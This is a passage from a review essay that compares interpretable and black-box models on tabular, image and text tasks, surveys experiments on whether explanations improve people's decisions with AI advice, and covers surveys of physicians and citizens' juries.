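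The argument assumes that errors occur at random and with the same probability in everyone's records. Arrest records might not satisfy this assumption, because police may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. The argument also depends on what the lender has recorded. If the lender added income to its two inputs, some of the apparent noise could become predictable.

### When interpretability has to cost accuracy

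Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume that someone has already decided which models in a class count as interpretable, and that the computer picks whichever permitted model makes the fewest errors on the training records. They also assume that new cases come from the same source as those records. A trained model's error then has two parts:

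error = error of the best model in the class + extra error from having limited data

The best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall, because interpretable models are a subset of all models. But choosing a model using training records adds some error, and this error is usually smaller when there are fewer models to choose from, since fewer of them can fit the records by luck.

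For example, suppose the best model in a complex class has an error of 15% and the best interpretable one has an error of 18%. Training on only 500 records might add six percentage points to the complex model's error and two to the interpretable model's, so the interpretable model would be more accurate, with an error of 20% compared with 21%. This extra error typically falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. With 50,000 records it would be 0.6 and 0.2 points, and the complex model would be more accurate, with an error of 15.6% compared with 18.2%.

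The analysis rules out any proof that requiring interpretability never reduces accuracy. It is compatible with the Rashomon argument, which gives conditions under which the best interpretable model is almost as accurate as the best model overall. Whether real datasets meet those conditions is an empirical question.

### Benchmarks before 2026

Much of the early evidence favoured simple models. Rudin and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Robert Holte, which found that very simple rules did surprisingly well on common test datasets. They also cite Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues' 2019 review of 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting medical outcomes. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average.

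For a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO released records of about 10,000 applicants for loans secured on their homes, with 23 inputs each, and asked contestants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model made of several small readable ones, and FICO gave the team a special award. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, reported that the model was as accurate as a black box. The contest is a good example of people assuming, without checking, that they needed a black box. It is weak evidence about lending in general, because it used one dataset, and one of the 23 inputs was itself a risk score that summarised other information.

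In a broader test, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven types of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all of them carefully over 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, reported that two types of GAM did best when accuracy and readability were considered together. These were the explainable boosting machine and a GAM that builds its curves with a neural network.

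Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, but they compared these methods only with each other, so their results don't measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by avoiding a black box. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did well. When the task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome, no method was consistently best. They also couldn't reliably predict the best method from features of the dataset, such as its size or how evenly the outcomes were split.

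These results matter for comparisons with black boxes in predicting default, rearrest and sepsis, which are yes-or-no outcomes. A researcher who tests a black box against only one readable method may have picked one that happens to do badly on that dataset. Trying several would give a fairer estimate but take longer. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small needed much more training time.

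### Models trained in advance on artificial tables

For years, the strongest black boxes for tabular data were usually gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. A newer type of model now outperforms them on many standard tests. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one such model, a neural network that its developers trained only on artificial tables. A lender, for example, can give the network its past loans, their outcomes and the new applications together, and get predictions without further training. The version for predicting categories has 53 million parameters, which stay the same for every user.

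In its last step, the network predicts an applicant's outcome by averaging the outcomes of past borrowers, giving more weight to those it scores as more similar. A loan officer might find this reasoning familiar, but the similarity scores come from long lists of numbers the network computes for each borrower, and no one can tell from these numbers why two borrowers count as similar.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, the largest with more than 300,000 records. TabPFN-3 came first, and CatBoost was the best gradient-boosting method. The table gives average AUCs for these two and logistic regression on the full datasets and in two further experiments. One cut nine of the larger datasets to 750 records each. The other removed defaults from six of them until defaults were rare.

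| Method | All 14 datasets | 750 records | 15% default | 0.25% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 |

On the full datasets, TabPFN-3 led logistic regression by 0.050, which means it would correctly rank about five more of every 100 random pairs of a borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. It beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13. CatBoost already had about 70% of TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression, so the new type of model widened an existing gap.

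In 2021, Rudin and colleagues wrote that it is often difficult to beat logistic regression on tabular data and that neural networks generally have no advantage there. These results count against both statements, because the top four methods on the default datasets were all pretrained neural networks. But the study doesn't test the claim that some interpretable model can match the best black box, because it included no GAM, optimised tree or scoring system. Its logistic regression also had to give every numerical input a straight-line effect, so it couldn't learn a pattern such as risk rising steeply only above a certain level of debt. A GAM could, and might recover some of the 0.050.

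The results for small datasets are less favorable to interpretable models. In Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis, a complex model does worse with few records because it has too little information to choose well among many possibilities. CatBoost's results fit this account, since its lead over logistic regression almost disappeared at 750 records, but TabPFN-3 still led by 0.027. TabPFN-3's training on artificial tables gives it information about which patterns to expect before it receives any loan data, so a shortage of local records is no longer a strong reason to expect a simple model to perform better.

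Logistic regression, however, estimated the average default rate more accurately. TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression's average error was only 0.08 points. Underestimating the rate matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses could set aside too little. Baesens and colleagues note that banks often correct average risks in a separate step.

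### Where the missing accuracy comes from

A plain GAM does badly when the effect of one input depends strongly on another. Bicycle rentals are a good example, because commuters ride at different times from people out for pleasure. Suppose a city rents out these numbers of bicycles:

| | 8 a.m. | 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 200 |
| Weekend | 100 | 400 |

An additive model has one effect for the hour and one for the type of day, so it must predict the same difference between working days and weekends at both times. The real difference is +300 bicycles in the morning and −200 in the afternoon. The model's best prediction is +50 for both, so it is wrong by 125 bicycles for every combination of hour and type of day, no matter how much data it has.

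Koike tested several models on real hourly bicycle rentals. The explainable boosting machine had a root mean square error of 99.8 bicycles without pairwise terms and 49.4 with them. Two black boxes, a neural network and boosted trees, had errors of 56.1 and 40.6, so adding pairwise terms moved the readable model from far behind both black boxes to between them. On Koike's diabetes data, pairwise terms raised the readable model's AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831, and both black boxes were slightly below 0.825. Koike used default settings for most of these models, so careful tuning might change the order.

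Adding pairwise interaction terms recovers accuracy but gives people more maps to read. A hospital can find out whether it needs these terms by training the model with and without them and comparing the errors. If the difference is tiny, as in the diabetes data, the single-feature curves are enough.

An apparent accuracy gap can also arise partly from comparing a black box with an old score that nobody has optimised. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied a checklist that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of falling. They kept its 18 items and two thresholds but replaced the points, which experts had chosen by hand, with points chosen by a computer. They required that no item have negative points and that, for example, older age groups never get fewer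 points than younger ones.

| Model | AUC with the 18 items | AUC with 22 more variables |
|---|---|---|
| Existing checklist | 0.86 | not applicable |
| Checklist with new points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Boosted trees | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Choosing better points for the same items closes more than half of the 0.07 gap between the existing checklist and the boosted trees, so comparing only those two models would overstate how much accuracy is lost to interpretability. The remaining gap of 0.03 stayed the same when both models got more variables, such as measures of mobility and the type of ward. It therefore seems to arise because the checklist only adds up points and can't represent interactions. The study didn't test a GAM with pairwise terms, which might have narrowed the gap further.

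The accuracy gap can also be concentrated in a few cases. About 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States never reach a patient, partly because they deteriorate while one hospital after another refuses them. An organisation can offer a kidney out of turn to place it faster, but this is unfair to patients higher on the waiting list. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to predict whether any of the first 100 offers would succeed, and recommended considering a kidney for out-of-turn placement if success was unlikely.

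They used two readable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each model gave a recommendation only if its statistical uncertainty was too small to change the preferred action. If neither gave one, or they disagreed, the case went to boosted trees, which stood in for expert review. The table gives accuracy on 21,574 kidneys held out from training.

| Which readable model was confident | Share of kidneys | Boosted trees | Readable rules |
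|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 85.3% | 84.9% |
| Only the tree | 7.8% | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 65.3% | 60.6% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | 70.4% | no recommendation |

Overall, the combined system was right 80.2% of the time and the boosted trees alone 81.5%. For the large group of kidneys on which both readable models agreed, they did almost as well as the boosted trees. The 14.2% of kidneys for which only one model was confident accounted for about two-thirds of the extra loss from wrong decisions. Most of the difficult kidneys were of middling quality. A transplant organisation could avoid most of the loss by also referring that 14.2% to the black box, and would still use readable rules for nearly four kidneys in five.

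A gap of 1.3 percentage points can still affect many people. Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, the combined system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement and the boosted trees 2,079.

### What accuracy scores leave out

Most benchmarks give every method the same fixed records and the same measure of success. Rudin and colleagues argue that analysts in real projects inspect a model, notice something odd, correct the data or the target, and train it again. A readable model makes this easier, so its advantage may not appear in benchmarks that don't allow such corrections. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of individual cases, such as the asthma case. A proper test would give similar teams the same messy records, let some use only readable models and others only black boxes, and compare the results on new patients.

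The models in the kidney study learned from past decisions to accept or refuse kidneys, and some of those decisions may have been mistakes. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI system to compare 113 of the readable rules with published medical research, and it proposed reversing eight of them. One rule recommended placing certain kidneys out of turn because the donor had a high creatinine level, although the kidneys were otherwise of good quality. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can work as well as others after a transplant, but a model would score better on a benchmark for predicting that hospitals will refuse them. Doctors have not yet confirmed the proposed changes, but they could review 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 separate predictions.

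The fall study has a similar problem with its target. Falls were too rare to use directly, so Ganjkhanloo and colleagues labelled patients as high-risk if they had received a lot of intensive preventive care, and low-risk if they had received very little. This put 108 patients who fell in the low-risk group. The study also left out nearly 13,000 patients in the middle, who would have been the hardest to classify, so all the AUCs are probably higher than they would be on a ward. In the new checklist, a fall in the six months before admission is worth no points, down from five. A nurse who saw this would probably ask why, and the answer might be that the model predicts how much preventive care nurses give, not who falls. The boosted trees could have learned the same thing without anyone noticing.

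An accuracy score can also be out of date by the time anyone uses the model. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models hold up better when conditions change. Between the training loans and later ones from LendingClub, AUC fell by 0.039 for a neural network and by 0.020 for boosted trees, but rose by 0.020 for a logistic regression with eight inputs chosen by experts.

On intensive care records from 2008 to 2019, a neural network's AUC for predicting death fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while a logistic regression's went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas judges the logistic regression better because it was more stable. A hospital could reasonably prefer the neural network, since its worst AUC, 0.740, was still higher than the logistic regression's best. Some of the neural network's fall would also have happened even if nothing in the hospital had changed, because the 0.954 was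 measured on its own training records.

Lukas shows that a hospital shouldn't choose a model only by its score on old records. The hospital could hold back the most recent year of data and test every candidate on that. Few of the larger benchmarks do this. Baesens and colleagues, for instance, split each dataset into five parts and did not test specifically on later loans, though they call for tests across time and between institutions.

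### Images and text

Rudin's claim about simple models doesn't extend to images, sound or text, where she and her colleagues accept that neural networks predict best. For images, they argue that interpretable neural networks can be as accurate as ordinary ones. This is a different claim, because the interpretable model is also a large neural network.

There is fairly good evidence that interpretable neural networks can come close to the accuracy of standard ones. When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet in 2019, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the standard networks it was built on, and combining several prototype networks closed much of the gap. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model did about as well as a standard network on knee X-rays, but the same approach made more mistakes than a standard network when identifying birds.

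But prototype networks are less interpretable than scoring systems. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones. Prototype networks are only partially interpretable, because nobody can follow how they measure similarity. The small loss of accuracy therefore comes from making a model only partially interpretable, and no fully interpretable model is nearly as accurate as a neural network on photographs or scans.

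Text is even harder for interpretable models. A model that counts words can be readable and may be good enough for sorting simple messages, but it misses most of what depends on word order and context. Large language models handle these far better, and nobody has built a fully readable model with comparable abilities. A hospital that wants to use doctors' free-text notes can have people or software turn them into a table with named columns, such as whether the patient lives alone, and then train an interpretable model on it. The final model would be readable, but any software that filled in the columns could be a black box.

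## Controlled experiments with people who use model advice

An accurate model can still lead to bad decisions, because the outcome depends on how people act on its advice. Advocates of interpretable models and of post-hoc explanations both expect people to make better decisions when they can see how a model works, because they can then tell when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this by giving some people a model's advice alone and others the same advice with the model's formula or an explanation.

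### Overreliance, underreliance and team accuracy

Overreliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with a model's help. She would get 70 right on her own, and the model would get 80 right on its own. She might respond to its advice like this:

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
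|---|---|---|
| She follows the advice | 74 right decisions | 15 wrong decisions (overreliance) |
| She rejects the advice | 6 wrong decisions (underreliance) | 5 right decisions |

Together they get 79 right, which is nine more than she would get alone but one fewer than the model would. Researchers who want to know whether the combination is worth having calculate

gain = team accuracy − accuracy of the person or the model alone, whichever is higher

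Here the gain is −1 percentage point. A study that compared the team only with the officer would report an improvement of nine points.

Now suppose an explanation makes the officer more willing to accept everything the model recommends. She rejects only two of its 80 right recommendations, but follows 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The team gets 80 of the 100 cases right, so its accuracy has gone up even though she has become worse at catching mistakes. To show that an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers have to report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

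An experiment also has to measure decisions directly, because understanding a model, trusting it and deciding well with it do not always occur together. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, describes trust as a willingness to rely on a system and overreliance as behaviour that may result from too much trust. Overreliance can also come from a mistake or a wish to avoid responsibility.

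### People with AI compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they measured differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

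The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. For spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice. This is a problem for decision support, because organisations have most reason to buy a model when it is more accurate than their staff.

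Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence made a significant difference in this analysis. These results are averages over very different experiments, so some explanations may still help with some tasks.

A newer analysis by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, uses AI agents to find and summarise experiments on generative AI, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (by 0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a pattern to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Explanations could also produce this pattern just by making people more likely to follow an AI that was better than they were. The analysis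 excludes simple predictive models, so it offers little guidance on scoring systems or rule lists.

### Showing people the model's formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. The model was a linear formula that used either two of these facts or all eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

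The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practicing on ten apartments, participants priced 12 more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, so they understood it best. They also reported 0.25 points more confidence in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-input model as a black box, but they followed the predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, every group with a model did better than the group without one, though they would have done better still by copying the model.

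The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula had the information to spot this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who had a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country.

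For the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model, and then had a chance to revise them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight they gave the prediction is 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the two-input formula and the eight-input black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the unusual prices.

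These results count against the idea that people will catch a model's mistakes simply because they can read it. They are weaker evidence about whether readable models help developers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could see its large weight on bathrooms. Like the researchers who found the asthma effect, they had time to look for faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

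Predicting a model's output is only one kind of understanding. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) gave people either a decision tree or a list of weights, and they were worse at saying what change would alter the output than at predicting the output itself. A refused loan applicant usually needs to know what change would help, so testing only whether people can predict the output could make an explanation look more useful than it is.

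The kind of formula also matters, and length may be a poor guide to difficulty. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 334 responses to an online quiz about mathematical formulas. It scored formulas from 0 to 100 by how often people answered correctly and how confident they were. Each extra symbol lowered the estimated score by only 0.2 points, and each extra operation by a further 0.5. Each operation beyond basic arithmetic, such as a cosine, lowered it by another 3.4, and nesting one such operation inside another lowered it by 4.5 more. These estimates explained only about half of the variation in the scores, but they suggest that a scoring system with ten lines of addition could be easier to follow than a short formula with nested functions.

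### Explaining individual recommendations

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but they used models that were much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could help simply by persuading people to agree with the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed the model's advantage by using cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. The study recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two involved judging whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and the third used logic questions from the American law school admission test.

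About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanations highlighted either influential words chosen by LIME or phrases chosen by a researcher. For the law questions, the explanations were short written arguments. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and extra payments for high scores.

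On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting the answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, no type of explanation was significantly better than showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

This average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, these explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because most people could already see the AI's mistakes there. Bansal and colleagues also showed people arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

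On beer reviews, 70% of people who got the researcher's version of these adjustable explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The first group made no better decisions, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have chosen the explanations without gaining accuracy.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed these review tasks along with an experiment on detecting deceptive text. In the deception experiment, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The reanalysis found that explanations add much more to what people can already do in some tasks than in others. Readers learn nothing new from seeing "delicious" highlighted in a beer review, but few people know which words are typical of a fake review. Researchers could therefore test people without explanations first, then design explanations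 that supply what those people lack.

Medical students show the same split between right and wrong advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, paid 257 of them according to their performance on 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for an AI with accuracy *p*, the overall change would be

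4.3*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above about 52%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations would add about 2.5 points. A hospital might welcome that, but the gain comes from students accepting more advice, both correct and incorrect. Explanations would do net harm if an extra mistake did much more harm than an extra correct diagnosis did good.

### Doctors and other professionals

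Doctors might use explanations better than online participants do, because they can check them against their medical knowledge. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

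Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's estimates. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
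|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan notes that the biased models' explanations pointed to features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians still made many more mistakes than they would have alone. With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but this could have been chance, since the plausible effects ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm done by the advice.

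Specialists have also gained little from explanations of accurate advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might partly reflect extra practice because the neurosurgeons went through the three versions in sequence.

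Clinical training seems to offer some protection against persuasive explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used an AI tool to identify skin conditions. The tool explained its reasoning in fluent prose. These explanations influenced people with clinical training much less than the others, but still had some effect on them.

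Field experiments, in which people do real work, have had mixed results. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health competition. They made 3,002 decisions, some alone, some with recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some with recommendations and written reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the recommendations alone improved decisions, while adding reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. Most evaluators were community volunteers without specialist knowledge, and they had to screen many entries quickly, so doctors with more time might respond differently.

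An experiment at a large international fashion company is closer to the central dispute because it compared an interpretable model with one that employees couldn't interpret. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, concluded that interpretability could make employees' decisions worse. Rudin's argument suggests the opposite, though mistakes in a fashion business are much less serious than mistakes in treating patients. People who understand a formula may feel more qualified to overrule it, which is harmful if the formula is usually better than they are.

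*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), by contrast, reports a benefit from explanations. It argues that experts who can't assess a prediction can't correct it, so their expertise is largely lost. That is a good argument for giving experts something to check, but the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had this and still didn't use it well.

### Why the effects are often weak

Information overload is the best-supported explanation for the apartment-price results. People who saw the eight-input formula had the most information, and in the first two experiments they were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then tested the idea in a fourth experiment with 800 people. Half saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again made worse corrections than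 those with a black box when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one. The warning added no new information, so the formula had probably distracted people from facts already on the screen.

Overload doesn't explain the results with beer reviews, where the explanation was just a few highlighted words. People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining the explanation's content. This fits the results for the medical students and the competition evaluators, who became more likely to accept advice whether or not it was right. It fits the apartment experiments less well, because seeing the formula didn't make people follow ordinary predictions more closely.

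Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reasoned that if people skip over explanations, a design that makes them think first should help. They asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, with figures for taste and carbohydrates, but identified the right ingredient to remove only 75% of the time. In two designs, people saw the advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In three others, they had to do one of three things before seeing the advice: make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

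The table gives results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Making people think reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the benefit. The extra effort would be worthwhile mainly where following bad advice is much worse than ignoring good advice.

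People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, and people tended to prefer the designs that left them more exposed to its mistakes. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, the benefit when the AI was wrong was clear only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. The experiment shows that timing and effort matter, but because all five designs included explanations, it can't show whether the explanations themselves helped.

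ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information systems researcher, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when similarly encouraged to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. This is good evidence that a lender can improve how staff use advice without changing the model.

A third hypothesis is that explanations often give people no practical way to check the answer. A highlighted area on a scan shows which part of the image influenced the model, but a doctor still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Jabbour makes the related point that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 17% on the review tasks and 2% on the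 law questions said they had used them to check its reasoning. Checking a review takes a few seconds, while checking a legal argument means solving much of the problem again. But few participants did this checking even on the reviews, so difficulty can't be the whole reason.

Some people also have a reason to avoid an AI's explanation, and a better explanation wouldn't help them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed the influence of race or gender. Many chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment.

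Each of these hypotheses can be true for some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support, including explanations and probabilities for each possible answer, and found that none was best for every task. A warning about an unusual patient might help an overloaded nurse, while a radiologist with a difficult scan might need a second opinion that she sees only after forming her own.

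### Limits of the experiments

Much of the most detailed evidence comes from people paid small amounts for short online tasks. Participants in the apartment experiment earned between $1.00 and $2.50, and the meal experiment took about 15 minutes. People in these conditions have little reason to study a formula and no chance to learn over months where a model tends to fail. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had the right training, but they read written cases and had no patient to examine or colleague to consult.

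Short experiments also miss effects on skill. Grote notes that junior doctors tend to defer to models and may fail to develop an expert's judgement as a result. If they learned from a readable score which signs matter, its main benefit might appear years later, in decisions they made without it. People who used the two-input apartment formula in a pilot study may have learned from it in this way, because their estimates for new apartments were closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction.

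Most of these experiments tested explanations added to a model's advice, and few tested an interpretable model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one, but participants couldn't change its formula to remove the bathroom error, as a hospital could to remove the asthma effect. None gave professionals an optimised scoring system for some cases and a black box with post-hoc explanations for others. The evidence that explanations cause overreliance therefore doesn't show that doctors would make better decisions with a scoring system they could read.

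## Surveys of what professionals and the public want

In experiments, explanations have often failed to improve people's decisions, but most people still want them. How much they want explanations depends largely on whether researchers ask them to give up some accuracy in return.

### Physicians in 1980

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. Shortliffe had worked on MYCIN, the Stanford program that could display its rules.

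The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for such programs from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain advice came first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came second from last, with −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if it was very accurate.

The ratings don't quite support that conclusion. A doctor who doesn't expect a program to be perfect may still care a lot whether it is right 70% or 90% of the time. No item on the questionnaire required the physicians to choose between a program that gave explanations and a more accurate one that didn't.

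### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) studied two citizens' juries that weighed accuracy against explainability in 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question for several days, discuss it and vote. Each jury had 18 members, roughly matched to the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, who were paid £500 for five days' work. One expert witness argued for putting accuracy first and another for putting explanations first.

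The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the British data protection regulator, which helped commission the juries, gives their accuracy:

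- System A is right 75% of the time, and people can trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B is right 85% of the time, and people know which variables matter but not how.
- System C is right 95% of the time and gives no explanation.

The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
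| Job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Rehabilitation programme | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought a fast and correct answer mattered most, and noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to change their behaviour. Jurors also worried more about bias in records of hiring and crime than in medical data. No juror wanted an explanation in every context, and van der Veer and colleagues recommend different rules for different fields instead of a general right to an explanation.

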